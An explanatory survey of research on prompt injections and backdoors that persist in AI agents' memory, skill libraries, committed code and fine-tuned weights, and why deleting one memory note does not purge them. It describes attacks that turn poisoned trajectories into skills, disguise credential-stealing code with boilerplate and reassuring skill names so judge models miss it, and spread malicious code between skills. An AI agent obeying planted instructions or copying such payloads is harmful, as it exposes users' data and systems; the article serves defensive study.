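# Purging adversarial instructions from AI agents' skills, generated code and model weights

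## What agents store, and what a memory cleanup leaves behind

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model reads a request, calls a tool (a web search, a shell command, an edit to a file), reads the result and chooses again until the task ends. Many agents also save notes, procedures or program code from one task for use in the next, and some save training examples for the model itself. An attacker who gets an instruction into that material can keep steering the agent long after the conversation that introduced it. Purging the agent means removing that influence from every place it has reached, and deleting the one note an operator can see is rarely enough.

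The payload is the adversarial instruction or code whose effect the attacker wants to last. A carrier is whatever holds the payload, such as a memory entry, a stored procedure, a code file or the model's weights. Payloads move between carriers as an agent does its normal work, which causes most of the difficulty in purging them.

### How an instruction gets in and spreads

A language model receives the operator's standing rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page as a single run of text, and it has no reliable way to tell an instruction from text that only looks like one. Prompt injection exploits this by giving the agent text that it reads and treats as an instruction. The attacker usually plants this text in a web page, email or document that the agent will open during normal work, and never talks to the agent directly.

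If the system keeps nothing, the harm ends with the session, because the software discards the text the model was working from. If the agent has copied the instruction somewhere that it or another agent will read later, the model will receive it as new input and the process can start again. OpenAI's internal attack-testing system produced this in simulation, where agents copied an injection into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulated tool calls. Researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL showed injected text spreading between agents through persistent prompt files, and a one-paragraph warning cut the spread to near zero (The Hacker News, 2026, *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files*). Such a warning can help prevent spread, but it does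 not remove the text from files that already contain it.

Switching memory off may not stop the spread either. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents harmful goals and watched them pass those goals on to later agents. Some did so through shared files even when the memory feature was disabled.

### The stores

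*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as self-evolving if its own observations, actions or feedback update stored material that shapes its later behaviour. That material can be text, procedures, code or weights, and the type matters a good deal for cleanup.

Text memory is the simplest. Some agents keep a sliding window, a running record from which the oldest text drops out as new text comes in. Others put notes in a database and retrieve the few that seem most relevant to the task at hand. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Zombie Agents*, studied an infection confined to this layer. They write the agent's state as a pair $S = (\theta, M)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $M$ for its memory. The weights never change. After session $j$, an update function turns the old memory and the record of the session, $C_j$, into the new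 memory:

$$M_{j+1} = F_M(M_j, C_j)$$

If $C_j$ contains a poisoned page, the update can write the payload into $M_{j+1}$, and the agent can retrieve it in a later session on an unrelated subject.

Yang and colleagues tested this on two commercial models, Gemini-2.5-Flash and GLM-4.7-Flash. They first gave the agent tasks that led it to a poisoned page, then 20 harmless, unrelated tasks. In the sliding-window agent, ordinary injections disappeared once newer text pushed them out. The Zombie payload stayed in the window throughout because it induced the agent to write it down again each round. After 300 rounds of exposure, the database agent's 3,000 entries included about 240 copies of the payload, compared with roughly 100 for ordinary injections. When the agent retrieved 50 entries for a task, about 23 were malicious.

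The attack succeeded in about 77% of rounds when the agent kept raw history in memory. The rate fell to between 3% and 15% when the agent rewrote its experience into reflections or condensed lessons. Summarising therefore filters out much of the attack, but whatever remains may be worse because it now reads as a rule the agent has learned.

An infection of this kind is persistent, but in principle it has a simple cure. Everything the payload changed inside the agent is in $M$, so restoring a copy of $M$ from before the infected session restores the earlier agent exactly, although the same page could infect it again. The other stores have no such single restore point.

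A skill is a reusable procedure, written as instructions, code or both, that an agent retrieves from a skill library for later tasks. The agent may also add skills to the library. Agents usually make skills from trajectories, which are records of what the agent read, wrote and did during one task. The pattern goes back to Voyager (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), an agent that played the video game Minecraft using OpenAI's GPT-4, without changes to the model's weights. GPT-4 wrote a short program for a task, and the game ran it. GPT-4 then received any errors and game messages for another attempt, and a second GPT-4 instance judged whether the task had succeeded. If it had, Voyager added the program to the library, indexed by a numerical representation of its description. For each new task, Voyager retrieved the five programs with the closest descriptions and placed them in the prompt from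 which GPT-4 wrote the next program.

Two features of Voyager's design matter for security. It builds new skills from old ones, so a fault in one skill can reach others. Its skill library also works for agents that did not write it. AutoGPT solved none of four unfamiliar Minecraft tasks on its own, but with Voyager's library it solved three of them at least once in three attempts. A payload in the library would spread to other agents just as easily. Before storing a program, Voyager checked only whether it had done its job, so a program that did its job and something else would also pass.

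Agents also store information in the files and code they write for users, though few people would call these memory. Once a coding agent commits a script to a company's repository, the script runs on build servers and employees' machines even when the agent is off. Other agents read the script as part of the project, and no memory tool tracks it.

The last store is the model's weights, the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it responds. Fine-tuning adjusts these numbers by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Engineers often leave the original weights alone and train an adapter, a small, detachable set of added weights that holds the result of the fine-tuning. Poisoned examples may leave a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. Without the trigger, a backdoored model can look normal. The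 term "backdoor" also applies to a skill that misbehaves only under some condition.

A procedure can reach a model's weights even if the written instructions for it are removed from the training data. *FailForge* (2026), a method for training coding agents, gives a teacher model a written skill and records the trajectories in which the skill helps it succeed. It then removes the skill's text, leaves the teacher's actions and reasoning unchanged, and fine-tunes a student model on the result. The student never sees the written skill, so it has to learn the procedure from these actions and reasoning. The method's purpose is benign, but anyone who later searched the training data for the skill's wording would find nothing, and the student would still behave as the skill prescribes.

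### One poisoned page, five carriers

Suppose a developer asks a company's coding agent to repair a failing build, the automated process that turns source code into a working program. The agent searches the web and opens a troubleshooting page where an attacker has planted a payload, in this case an instruction to make projects download a helper program from a server the attacker controls. The repair works and nobody looks further. Over the next month, the company's ordinary routines put the payload, or its effect, in five places. Then someone notices an odd note in the agent's memory and deletes it.

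| Carrier | How the payload got there | After the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory | The log records the page as the agent read it | Still in the log |
| Summary | The agent saves a note on how it fixed the build as a memory entry | Gone |
| Skill | The agent turns the episode into a procedure for failing builds, with the download as one step | Still in the library, ready for the next failing build |
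| Committed file | The agent adds the download to the project's build script | Still runs at every build |
| Fine-tuning batch | The company collects successful trajectories and trains an adapter on them | Batch and adapter both unchanged |

The deletion removes one of the five carriers. If the developer's original session is still open, it is a sixth, because the text of the page is still in the model's context.

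Experiments on secrets, which are easier to score than instructions, show the same pattern. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) told an agent a made-up private code, let the memory software build a summary, and deleted the original record. A second agent went through the same steps with a neutral message in place of the code. When asked one direct question, the first agent revealed the code in 68% of cases on one set of 200 profiles and 64% on another, while the second never did. The summaries were just the records joined word for word, so the figures show that an agent can read a leftover code, not how often a real summariser would leave one. In a further test, only the code's separate parts and a public rule for combining them survived, but three models still reassembled the code in 62–99% of cases.

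### Four meanings of "removed"

An operator who reports that the payload has been removed might mean that the source is gone, that everything made from it is out of use, that the bad behaviour no longer shows up in tests, or that the agent now matches one that was never exposed to the payload. In practice, some of these can be true when others are not.

Most memory tools offer source deletion, which deletes the memory record itself. In *Forgetting Without Restarting*, Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured its effect on agents mid-session, after the target information had already passed into answers, summaries and plans. The information still leaked in 86–100% of episodes across three test suites, exactly as often as when they deleted nothing.

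A more thorough cleanup also withdraws the record's descendants, which are anything produced using it, such as a summary, a skill or a fine-tuned model. Withdrawing an item means taking it out of use before deciding whether to delete or repair it. In the running example, the skill, the script and the adapter would be withdrawn along with the note. When Saleh and colleagues removed or rebuilt every summary that drew on the deleted record, recovery of the secret fell to zero. However, their test software kept complete provenance, the record of which inputs each stored item was made from. Shang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Self-Evolution Backfires* that real skill libraries generally do not record which older skills the agent had in view when it wrote a new one.

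Shang and colleagues studied skills that were faulty without any attacker involved. As the library grew, the agent's success rate fell 12.3 points from its peak. Removing the eight faulty skills recovered 1.7 points, and removing their descendants as well recovered 6.7 points in total. The exact split is unreliable because the study used only fifty tasks and its confidence intervals were about thirty points wide. Still, the larger recovery after removing the descendants is what one would expect if later skills had inherited the fault.

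Clean tests are a different sort of evidence, because they concern what the agent does and say nothing directly about what it stores. Lin and colleagues give the idea a precise form. For a deletion target $X$, let $F_X(M_t)$ be the memory after deletion and $Q_X$ a declared range of test questions. Verified forgetting then requires

$$\Pr_{q \sim Q_X}\left[\mathrm{Expose}_X(q, F_X(M_t)) = 1\right] \le \varepsilon$$

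The chance that a question drawn from a given range exposes the target must stay below a limit fixed in advance. The guarantee therefore depends on which questions the range includes. Yao and colleagues simply told the agent to forget the information. On one suite, the usual task question then produced no leaks, largely because answering it didn't require the information. When they asked the agent six different questions, at least one exposed the information in every episode.

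Their most informative test measured which provider an agent chose, rather than whether it leaked words. A user had ruled out one of two similar providers and later revoked that preference. An agent never given the preference avoided the provider 32% of the time. After they deleted the memory record of the preference, an agent still avoided the provider every time. When they also deleted the original message, an agent avoided it 80% of the time. Neither of these two agents ever mentioned the reason, so a check that searched their output for forbidden text would have passed both. An adversarial payload is much more like a preference than a secret code, because what matters is what the agent does.

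An agent may stop revealing information that its memory store still contains. *MemCut* (2026), a benchmark of 456 invented secrets, compares what an agent recovers through its ordinary retrieval with what the same model recovers when the experimenters hand it the surviving evidence. Deleting the disclosure reduced recovery through ordinary retrieval far more than recovery from the surviving evidence. Even after the deletion of ten more conversation turns chosen by a model, 39–76% of the secrets could still be recovered from the remaining evidence. Chen and colleagues argue that the burden of proof is heavier for recovery than for attack, because one successful path is enough to establish an attack, while a claim that the system has recovered must cover the places where the influence could become active again.

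The most demanding meaning compares the agent with a twin that never met the payload. Yao and colleagues define it for a running session. Let $R_T$ be the agent's state after $T$ steps, $z$ the item to forget, and $R_T^{-z}$ the state the agent would have reached had $z$ never arrived. A forgetting operation $U$ is exact if

$$U(R_T, z) = R_T^{-z}$$

This requires more than withdrawal. When they removed the item and everything derived from it, the leaks stopped, but the agent's tool calls still differed from the twin's. The twin had a summary and a plan built from the harmless parts of the session, and the stripped agent had neither. To close the gap, they went back to the last point before the item arrived and replayed the rest of the session without it. If the item arrived at step $\tau$ of a $T$-step session, the replay takes $T - \tau + 1$ steps. They prove that no exact method can guarantee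 fewer unless it can trace influence more finely than their records allow. In a 40-step session with the poisoned page at step 31, the replay takes 10 steps.

The proof covers only state that the software can reconstruct, not model weights or actions already committed to the outside world. Replaying the coding agent's session would give it a clean summary and a clean plan, but it would not remove the build script from machines that have run it, and it would leave the adapter unchanged. If a model's weights have absorbed the payload, the remedies are detaching the adapter, retraining, or machine unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen training data. The old trajectory also needs attention, because the next fine-tuning batch can pick it up from an archive that the agent never reads, even if the agent matches its twin perfectly.

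## How a poisoned interaction becomes a reusable skill

In the running example, the agent itself wrote the poisoned procedure for handling failing builds, working from its log of a repair that had worked. The attacker had no access to the skill library and didn't need any, because the agent's ordinary learning software copied the attacker's instructions into it.

### Four steps from record to skill

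Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillJack*, a technical report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, divide that software into four steps. It loads a record of past experience, transforms the record into a skill, saves the skill in the library, and routes it to later tasks that seem to call for it. If $e$ is the record, $\pi_L$ the loading step and $\pi_T$ the transformation, the new skill is

$$s = \pi_T(\pi_L(e))$$

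For a later request, the router consults the request and the library. It has no need of $e$.

Systems differ in how they turn an interaction into a skill. *SkillX* (Wang, Yu et al., 2026) starts from trajectories in which an agent succeeded. A model compresses each one into an ordered plan, leaving out exploration and dead ends. For each step, it writes a skill with a name, a description of inputs and outputs, and the pattern of tool calls that carries out the step. It also writes short notes on how to use individual tools. SkillX then merges near-duplicates and applies two filters. The first drops skills unlikely to carry over to other settings, for instance because they depend on extra software packages. The second drops skills that call tools or parameters that don't exist. Neither filter checks where the trajectory came from, and a skill that emails private files to a stranger would pass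 both if the email tool exists and the call is well formed.

Let $D_k$ be the library after $k$ rounds, $E_k$ the skills extracted in the current round, and $\phi$ the merging and filtering. The update is

$$D_{k+1} = D_k \cup \phi(E_k)$$

The trajectories enter this formula only through $E_k$, so deleting them after their skills are in the library does not change $D_{k+1}$. An attacker who can influence only the experience can therefore end up with a separately stored skill. SkillX also gathers each new round of trajectories from an agent using the current library, so a bad skill can affect the trajectories from which later skills are extracted. An attack called EvoMal spreads malicious code from old skills to new ones.

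*Anything2Skill* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) accepts a wider range of material, including manuals, dialogues and logs. The system cuts each record into passages, looks for possible skills in each passage, and expands each candidate into a structured entry that states when to use the skill, when not to, the steps, the constraints and the expected output. If the passage doesn't support the planned procedure, the system returns nothing. It also keeps the source file and position of each passage, which provide data for the provenance graphs used to withdraw descendants. The evidence check establishes only that the source described the procedure, so a skill can pass it and still be malicious.

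### What SkillJack measured

Ying and colleagues fed both systems the same 150 trajectories, written in the format of AppWorld, a simulated set of nine everyday apps. In 65 of them, a harmful action appeared as part of a routine chore. Another 65 paired the same broad kinds of action with openly malicious wording, and 20 were clean. The harms were leaking data, gaining excessive privileges, making unauthorised payments and leaving a backdoor. The model DeepSeek-v4-flash did all the extracting, routing and judging. In this design, the attacker can add records to the agent's experience but cannot edit the library, the extraction code or the router.

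A judge model classified the 65 disguised trajectories as malicious or benign, then did the same for the skills generated from them.

| System | Disguised trajectories that yielded a skill | Trajectories flagged | Derived skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillX | 100% | 98.5% | 11.4% |
| Anything2Skill, reading documents | 41.5% | 100% | 44.4% |
| Anything2Skill, reading conversations | 10.8% | 100% | 28.6% |

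A simple search for suspicious patterns showed a similar fall in SkillX, from 44.6% to 11.0%. Openly malicious trajectories worked less well for the attacker. The judge flagged 27% of the SkillX skills that came from them, and Anything2Skill's document mode produced no skills from them. The yield was low in conversation mode because that mode accepts only the user's turns as evidence, and the harmful actions were in the assistant's turns.

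The SkillX figure probably overstates how well turning trajectories into skills disguises harm. Its 65 trajectories became 264 skills, about four each. One trajectory that copied a user's song library to an outside address became two skills, one to fetch all the songs and another to email them. Fetching songs is harmless, so a judge is right to pass that skill. Some of the fall in detection from 98.5% to 11.4% may therefore come from splitting a harmful procedure into pieces, several of them harmless, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of changed wording. Anything2Skill's document mode is a fairer comparison because it made roughly one skill per trajectory, and detection there still fell by more than half.

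The judge misses disguised skills partly because of their names and descriptions. Ying and colleagues took 30 of the disguised SkillX skills and varied how much of each the judge could see. It flagged 36.7% when shown only the content, but 10% when also shown the name and description. For Anything2Skill, the figures were 46.7% and 26.7%. The extractor writes the name and description from the innocent story in the trajectory, so the judge receives a reassuring summary along with the code and seems to rely on it. But even without the names and descriptions, the judge still missed 19 of the 30 SkillX skills. A line of code that sends a file to an address may be theft or a legitimate transfer depending on whose address it is, and the skill's text often doesn't include that information.

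### Later tasks and deletion

A malicious skill in the library has no effect until the router picks it. In SkillX, 18 of 32 tasks chosen to suit the attack (56.2%) led to a skill that counted as a violation, as did 3 of 15 clean tasks (20%). In Anything2Skill, 89.2% of 65 attack tasks led to such a violation, and 95% of 20 clean tasks retrieved a malicious skill.

These rates depend heavily on what was in the libraries. In the SkillX test, 305 of the 356 skills were poisoned. The Anything2Skill test used a simple word-matching retriever and a bank of 30 skills, all from poisoned trajectories. A high rate on clean tasks is unsurprising when there are no clean skills to retrieve, and it is little guide to the rate in a library where poisoned skills are rare.

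Success was also measured by a proxy, at the routing step where a skill is chosen. A task counted as triggered if the chosen skill satisfied a combination of the pattern search and the judge. No action ran against a live service. A skill that both detectors missed could not count as a success, so the trigger rates may leave out some of the best-disguised skills. In a small extra check, the model wrote code with the skills in its prompt. The code matched dangerous patterns on three of four poisoned tasks and neither of two clean ones, but nobody ran it.

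The deletion test used SkillX and 25 attack tasks. The attack triggered in 17 tasks (68%) when the poisoned trajectory was placed directly in the model's context, and in 10 (40%) when the model used the skill library instead. Ying and colleagues then deleted the source trajectories and retested the library, and the attack triggered in 8 tasks (32%). The headline figure of 80% persistence is the ratio of 8 tasks to 10, with a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 94%.

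I would put little weight on the 80% in any case.

Deleting the trajectories didn't change the skill library, so the router was choosing from the same skills before and after, and the two lost tasks may be ordinary variation between runs. The solid finding is that a memory cleanup doesn't remove a payload that has become a skill, although the payload triggered less often in that form than through direct exposure.

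Ying and colleagues tested some defences on 15 SkillX tasks. When a model reviewed each skill before it entered the library, the attack still triggered in one task. Blocking runtime actions that matched a list of risky patterns stopped it in all 15. With both defences, it triggered in two, because the review removed some skills and the router then picked others whose actions weren't on the list. Differences of one or two tasks are too small to rank the defences. In Anything2Skill, the attack still triggered in 85% of tasks with the same list, because extraction had reworded the actions. A longer list, written after those failures, cut the rate to 20%.

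### Other ways to poison skill formation

SkillJack does not establish how much poisoned material an attacker needs. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount in tests on two systems. SkillClaw learns from the pooled sessions of many users, while Trace2Skill analyses individual trajectories before combining the lessons. With three poisoned records in a batch of 30, the unwanted behaviour entered the written skill in 546 of 600 SkillClaw trials and 369 of 600 Trace2Skill trials. In a smaller SkillClaw test, one poisoned record succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two records succeeded in 21 of 25, and three succeeded in all 25.

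The jump from one record to two makes sense because these systems are meant to discard accidents and keep whatever recurs and seems to help. A behaviour that an attacker can repeat across several tasks therefore meets the same standard as a real lesson. Diluting the poisoned records helped only a little, as three in a batch of 100 still succeeded in 22 of 25 trials. However, Chen and colleagues had switched off SkillClaw's optional quality checks and measured only the text of the skill. A trial rule that required support from at least three users and three distinct clusters of records blocked all 25 single-source attacks, though someone with several accounts might still get round it.

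In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) limited the attacker to submitting requests, as an ordinary user can, without supplying finished records. The requests led the agent to perform an extra action under a particular condition, and the skill-writing model then learned this rule from the agent's own logs. The researchers tested the resulting skills on new tasks that didn't mention the rule. They counted a success only when the agent both answered correctly and performed the exact extra action, here a harmless marker. The success rate was 45.6% in a system called SkillOpt and 51.1% in Trace2Skill, against 51.7% when they wrote the rule directly into a skill, so write access to the skill library would have gained this attacker very little. The agent completed only about half of the triggered tasks correctly, so the extra action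 accompanied nearly every correct answer.

In *EvoSkill Injection*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) fed agents invented conversations in which a user praised a harmful answer and asked the agent to save it for reuse. Across three kinds of attack, the agents stored a harmful skill in 43.5–54.6% of attempts.

Unlike the studies described so far, *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses logs that contain nothing an investigator could in principle recognise as wrong. The attacker selects real, successful runs in which some behaviour was correct, and attaches notes that credit the success to that behaviour. The learning system then generalises the behaviour to tasks where it is a mistake. In data-analysis code, for example, renumbering the rows of a table is sometimes required and sometimes spoils the result. With 15 such runs, the attack made between 17.9% and 95.7% of previously correct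 answers wrong in the way the attacker intended, depending on the task and the system.

This makes purging difficult, because every underlying run is genuine and passed its check. A search for malicious text would find none, and an operator would have to withdraw a correct record because it led to the wrong lesson. The notes may be the weak point. On one language test in the AutoSkill system, accuracy was 24% under attack and returned to 96% when the researchers left the notes out. On the coding test, leaving them out made almost no difference.

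Zhang and colleagues also give a reason for caution about how widely SkillJack works. In their preliminary trials, its method produced a complete target behaviour in 3 of 9 cases on Trace2Skill and 0 of 9 on AutoSkill. In their main experiments, which score wrong answers on later tasks, its success rates ranged from 12.4% to 84.4%. The two sets of results measure different things, but are otherwise hard to reconcile.

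*When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents BadEvolve, the most effective of the task-based attacks. The attacker adds practice tasks, with instructions and reference answers, to the set from which an agent learns. BadEvolve tests the tasks on a stand-in agent and checks in turn whether the attacker's rule got into a skill, whether the agent loaded that skill, whether it followed the rule, and whether the intended effect occurred. It then revises the tasks to address whichever stage failed. Across four learning systems and three benchmarks, the average success rate was 79.6%, against 37.6% for the query-only method of Luo and colleagues. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by only 1.1 percentage points. However, the attacker needed to supply a large share of the training tasks, with 20 poisoned tasks alongside 40 or 50 clean ones.

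### Persistence without a cleanup test

The success rates in these studies aren't directly comparable because one study counts text in a skill file and another counts wrong answers. The studies' tests of persistence differ just as much.

| Study | What the attacker supplies | What the researchers tested afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ying and colleagues | Finished trajectories | Same tasks after deleting the source trajectories |
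| Chen and colleagues | A few records in a shared batch | The skill's text, after one round of learning |
| Luo and colleagues | Requests only | New tasks, after up to five rounds of harmless learning |
| Kim and colleagues | Invented conversations | Questions in a new session |
| Zhang and colleagues | Selected successful runs, with notes | New tasks |
| Lin and colleagues | Practice tasks | New tasks, with and without the trigger |

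All six found that the payload outlasted the interaction that introduced it, at least as text in a saved skill. The evidence on cleanup comes from SkillJack's 25 tasks. The query-only, SkillPoison and BadEvolve experiments and the batch experiments on SkillClaw and Trace2Skill did not delete the source material or test whether withdrawing the poisoned skill would have been enough.

Luo and colleagues tested whether the problem fades by itself. After the attack on SkillOpt, they gave the system up to five further updates, each from 40 fresh, harmless trajectories. The attack's success rate stayed between 42.2% and 46.7%, with no steady decline. An operator therefore can't count on later good examples to displace the bad rule once the attack stops.

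BadEvolve's four stages also show how a poisoned library can look clean. When Lin and colleagues were tuning a simpler attack for comparison, one revision raised the rate at which the rule entered the skills from 40% to 80%, but the rate at which the agent loaded those skills fell to zero. A test of the agent's behaviour would then have found nothing wrong, even though the rule was still in the library and a change to the router or to a skill's description could bring it into use.

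## How malicious code spreads from old skills to new ones

Once a malicious skill is in the library, it can spread to new skills without any more poisoned records. A self-improving coding agent, like Voyager, often uses a few similar stored skills as examples when it writes and saves a new one. If one of the examples contains a payload and the agent copies it, the library now holds two malicious skills. The agent wrote and named the second one, so neither its authorship nor its name helps identify the attacker.

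In the running example, suppose a developer asks the coding agent for a tool that prepares a project for testing. The agent retrieves its procedure for handling failed builds as a model, finds that it downloads a helper program, and includes the same download in the new tool. If an operator later deletes the build procedure, the testing tool remains and still downloads the program.

An agent can also call a malicious skill, which runs the stored code unchanged. Calls are easier to deal with than copies because the skill's name appears in the log, so an operator can block it, and removing the skill prevents further calls. When an agent copies the code instead, the original may never run, and the agent runs its own version under a name that no blocklist contains.

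### Eight planted skills

*EVOMAL* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents copy payloads in this way. SkillJack started from poisoned records, whereas EvoMal starts with finished malicious skills, which an attacker could publish in a marketplace that the agent draws on. The researchers combined a simple coding agent with Voyager's retrieval software and a library of 232 harmless programming helpers, then added eight malicious skills. Each malicious skill did an ordinary job, such as running a project's tests, but also contained code to steal credentials. The researchers surrounded that code with boilerplate that looked like something every skill had to include. The credentials were fake, and the server that received them ran on the researchers' own machine.

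The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. Wu and colleagues kept the 153 whose descriptions mentioned programming tools, and asked the agent to write a reusable tool for each. The agent saw the source code of the five closest skills but could not call them. This setup isolates copying, but it doesn't show how often an agent would copy a skill that it could also call.

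Across six models, between 20.3% of tasks (GPT-OSS and MiniMax) and 41.8% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) added a newly written malicious skill. The eight planted skills led to between 31 and 64 new ones, depending on the model. Most of the copies worked. With DeepSeek, for example, the payload contacted the test server in 62 of the 64 tasks that produced a malicious skill.

The rate of spread is how often the agent saw a planted skill multiplied by how often it copied one it had seen. The agent saw a planted skill 78.4% of the time with every model, because the retriever works the same way whichever model is writing. The copying rate ranged from 25.9% to 53.3%. It was highest for DeepSeek, the largest of the six models, so size did not protect against copying.

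Much of the spread depended on the boilerplate. When the researchers removed it and left only the payload, DeepSeek's copying rate fell to 11.1%. In a control run whose skills had neither payload nor boilerplate, DeepSeek copied the harmless helper code in 13.7% of tasks. Without the boilerplate, it therefore seems to have copied malicious code about as readily as any other code, which suggests that ordinary imitation is enough to start the spread.

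These rates depend on how well the planted skills fit the work. DeepSeek's rate was 18.7% on the 347 tasks that the researchers had set aside, and 25.8% across all 500. It copied a planted skill in 84% of tasks from pytest, a testing tool, and in none from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. When Wu and colleagues rewrote the skills' descriptions to suit one kind of task, the highest rate was 86.7% (13 of 15 tasks), for Qwen3 on pytest tasks. Qwen3 copied the harmless versions in 7 of the same 15.

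The attacker doesn't need to plant many skills. With DeepSeek, a single planted skill gave a rate of 19.6%, and sixteen gave 43.1%, barely more than eight did. Shrinking the harmless part of the library from 232 skills to 64 had a larger effect and raised the rate to 60.1%, because the planted skills then competed with fewer others to be among the five shown to the agent.

### Imitation without an attacker

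Other research supports the idea that coding agents copy bad code because it is there. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) took real C and C++ projects, removed the code at the site of a known memory-safety bug, and asked an agent to fill the gap. They gave the agent the same task in two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere was secure and one where it was insecure.

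Across 20 such pairs and five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, secure solutions were on average 35.4 percentage points less common in the insecure version. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of secure solutions fell from 91% to 42%. Ignorance alone doesn't explain the drop, because three of the agents found the bug 69.9% of the time when the researchers asked them to review the vulnerable code they had just written. When asked in a separate conversation why they had written it that way, they cited similar vulnerable code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time.

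This is weaker evidence about payloads than it may seem, because an insecure function often just lacks a safety check, and leaving out a check is easier than reproducing working code that steals credentials.

*SoK* (2025), by contrast, drew on 200 vulnerable functions and found that models resisted reproducing a flaw from a single example. The amount of bad code may explain part of the disagreement. In a second experiment by Sun and colleagues, agents wrote web applications alongside existing ones and were told to follow the existing style. The harm grew as the number of insecure existing applications rose from one to five. A library filling up with infected skills is closer to this experiment than to a single example.

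### What happened after a takedown

Wu and colleagues simulated the obvious response to a malicious marketplace skill, which is to take it down. They let the library change over five further rounds. In each round, the agent worked through all 153 tasks. The software then discarded a random half of the library, not counting any planted skills, and filled the gaps with a random selection of the agent's new skills. The researchers kept the eight planted skills listed throughout in one version of the test and withdrew them after the initial round in the other.

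Withdrawing the planted skills did not stop malicious code from spreading in Qwen3. The share of its tasks that added a malicious skill rose from 34.6% to 68%, about the same as the 66.7% it reached with the planted skills still listed. By then, the code was spreading only through skills that Qwen3 had written. Gemma4's share rose about five percentage points to 29.4%, and Devstral's ended at 92% of its starting rate.

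Wu and colleagues count these three models as still infected. The rates for DeepSeek and MiniMax fell almost at once to 2% and 3% of their starting levels, which is a return to baseline. GPT-OSS fits neither group because its rate had only halved by the fifth round. The infection might have died out later, but the agent was still writing new malicious skills at that point.

Retrieval, rather than a model's tendency to copy, explains which models recovered. When shown planted skills in the first round, DeepSeek copied them more often than Gemma4 did, yet DeepSeek's infection collapsed and Gemma4's grew. Over the five rounds after the takedown, the retriever never showed DeepSeek or MiniMax a malicious skill that the model itself had written, in 765 tasks each. For the other four models, it did so between 287 and 741 times. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to the kind of skill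 each model writes. Qwen3 and Gemma4 wrote general-purpose helpers that matched many unrelated tasks, while DeepSeek and MiniMax wrote skills specific to the task at hand.

### A reproduction number for skills

Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of others that one infected individual infects. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) applies the idea to agents that infect each other through memory. Wu and colleagues apply it to skills. They treat a malicious skill in the library as the infected individual, and the malicious skills that the agent writes by copying it as those it infects.

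Suppose the retriever shows a given malicious skill to the agent in $q$ tasks per round, on average. The agent copies it with probability $c$ each time, which produces $cq$ new malicious skills. Only some of the new skills get a place in the next round's library, so let $\phi$ be the share that do. The expected number of offspring is then

$$\rho = c \times q \times \phi$$

If these values stay constant, a library that starts with $Z_0$ malicious skills will contain on average $Z_0\rho^t$ of them after $t$ rounds. The infection tends to grow if $\rho$ is above one, although a small one can still die out by chance, and it shrinks toward zero if $\rho$ is below one.

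Suppose an agent copies half the malicious skills it sees ($c = 0.5$) and a library admits half of all new skills ($\phi = 0.5$). If the retriever offers each malicious skill as an example in three tasks per round, $\rho$ is 0.75, and eight malicious skills fall to about two after five rounds. If it offers each one in five tasks per round, $\rho$ is 1.25, and the eight grow to about 24. The outcomes differ only because the retriever offers the malicious code more often in the second case.

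The replacement rate enters through $\phi$. If a library has $B$ replaceable entries, replaces a share $r$ of them each round, and the agent writes $S$ new skills, there are $rB$ places to fill, so

$$\phi = \min\left(1, \frac{rB}{S}\right)$$

With 232 replaceable entries and 153 new skills, $\phi$ is 0.38 when the library replaces a quarter of its entries each round, 0.76 when it replaces half, and 1 when it replaces three quarters. Each malicious copy is therefore more likely to become an example for the next one if the library takes in new skills quickly.

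Wu and colleagues tested these three rates on DeepSeek. At a quarter, the infection fell back to its single-round level. At a half, it levelled off at around 53% of tasks, and at three quarters it reached 60.1% and was still rising in the fifth round. They describe this as a threshold between decay and sustained growth. However, DeepSeek's infection collapsed at the middle rate once the planted skills were gone, so those skills seem to have stayed listed in these runs. The results therefore show that fast turnover amplifies an attack in progress, but they provide little evidence about recovery after a takedown. Time may also explain some of the gap between the rates. After five rounds at the slowest rate, about a quarter of the original harmless entries would remain to compete with the malicious ones, compared with about 3% at the middle rate.

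Keeping $\rho$ below 1 doesn't guarantee safety, because the formula counts new copies and ignores old ones that stay in the library. In the takedown test, half the old entries survived each round and could serve as examples again. If that happened in the case above where $\rho$ is 0.75, each malicious skill would lead to an average of 1.25 in the next round (0.5 surviving and 0.75 new), and the infection would grow.

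### Why the prediction failed for DeepSeek

Wu and colleagues estimated $c$, $q$ and $\phi$ for each model from the first round and compared the result with what happened after the takedown. The last column below is the average factor by which the share of infected tasks changed each round.

| Model | $c$ | $q$ | $\phi$ | Predicted $\rho$ | Observed growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.44 | 18.3 | 0.91 | 7.3 | 1.15 |
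| Gemma4 | 0.32 | 18.5 | 0.76 | 4.4 | 1.04 |
| Devstral | 0.52 | 16.7 | 0.76 | 6.6 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.20 | 6.5 | 0.99 | 1.3 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax | 0.31 | 5.9 | 0.98 | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek | 0.45 | 12.3 | 0.99 | 5.5 | 0.46 |

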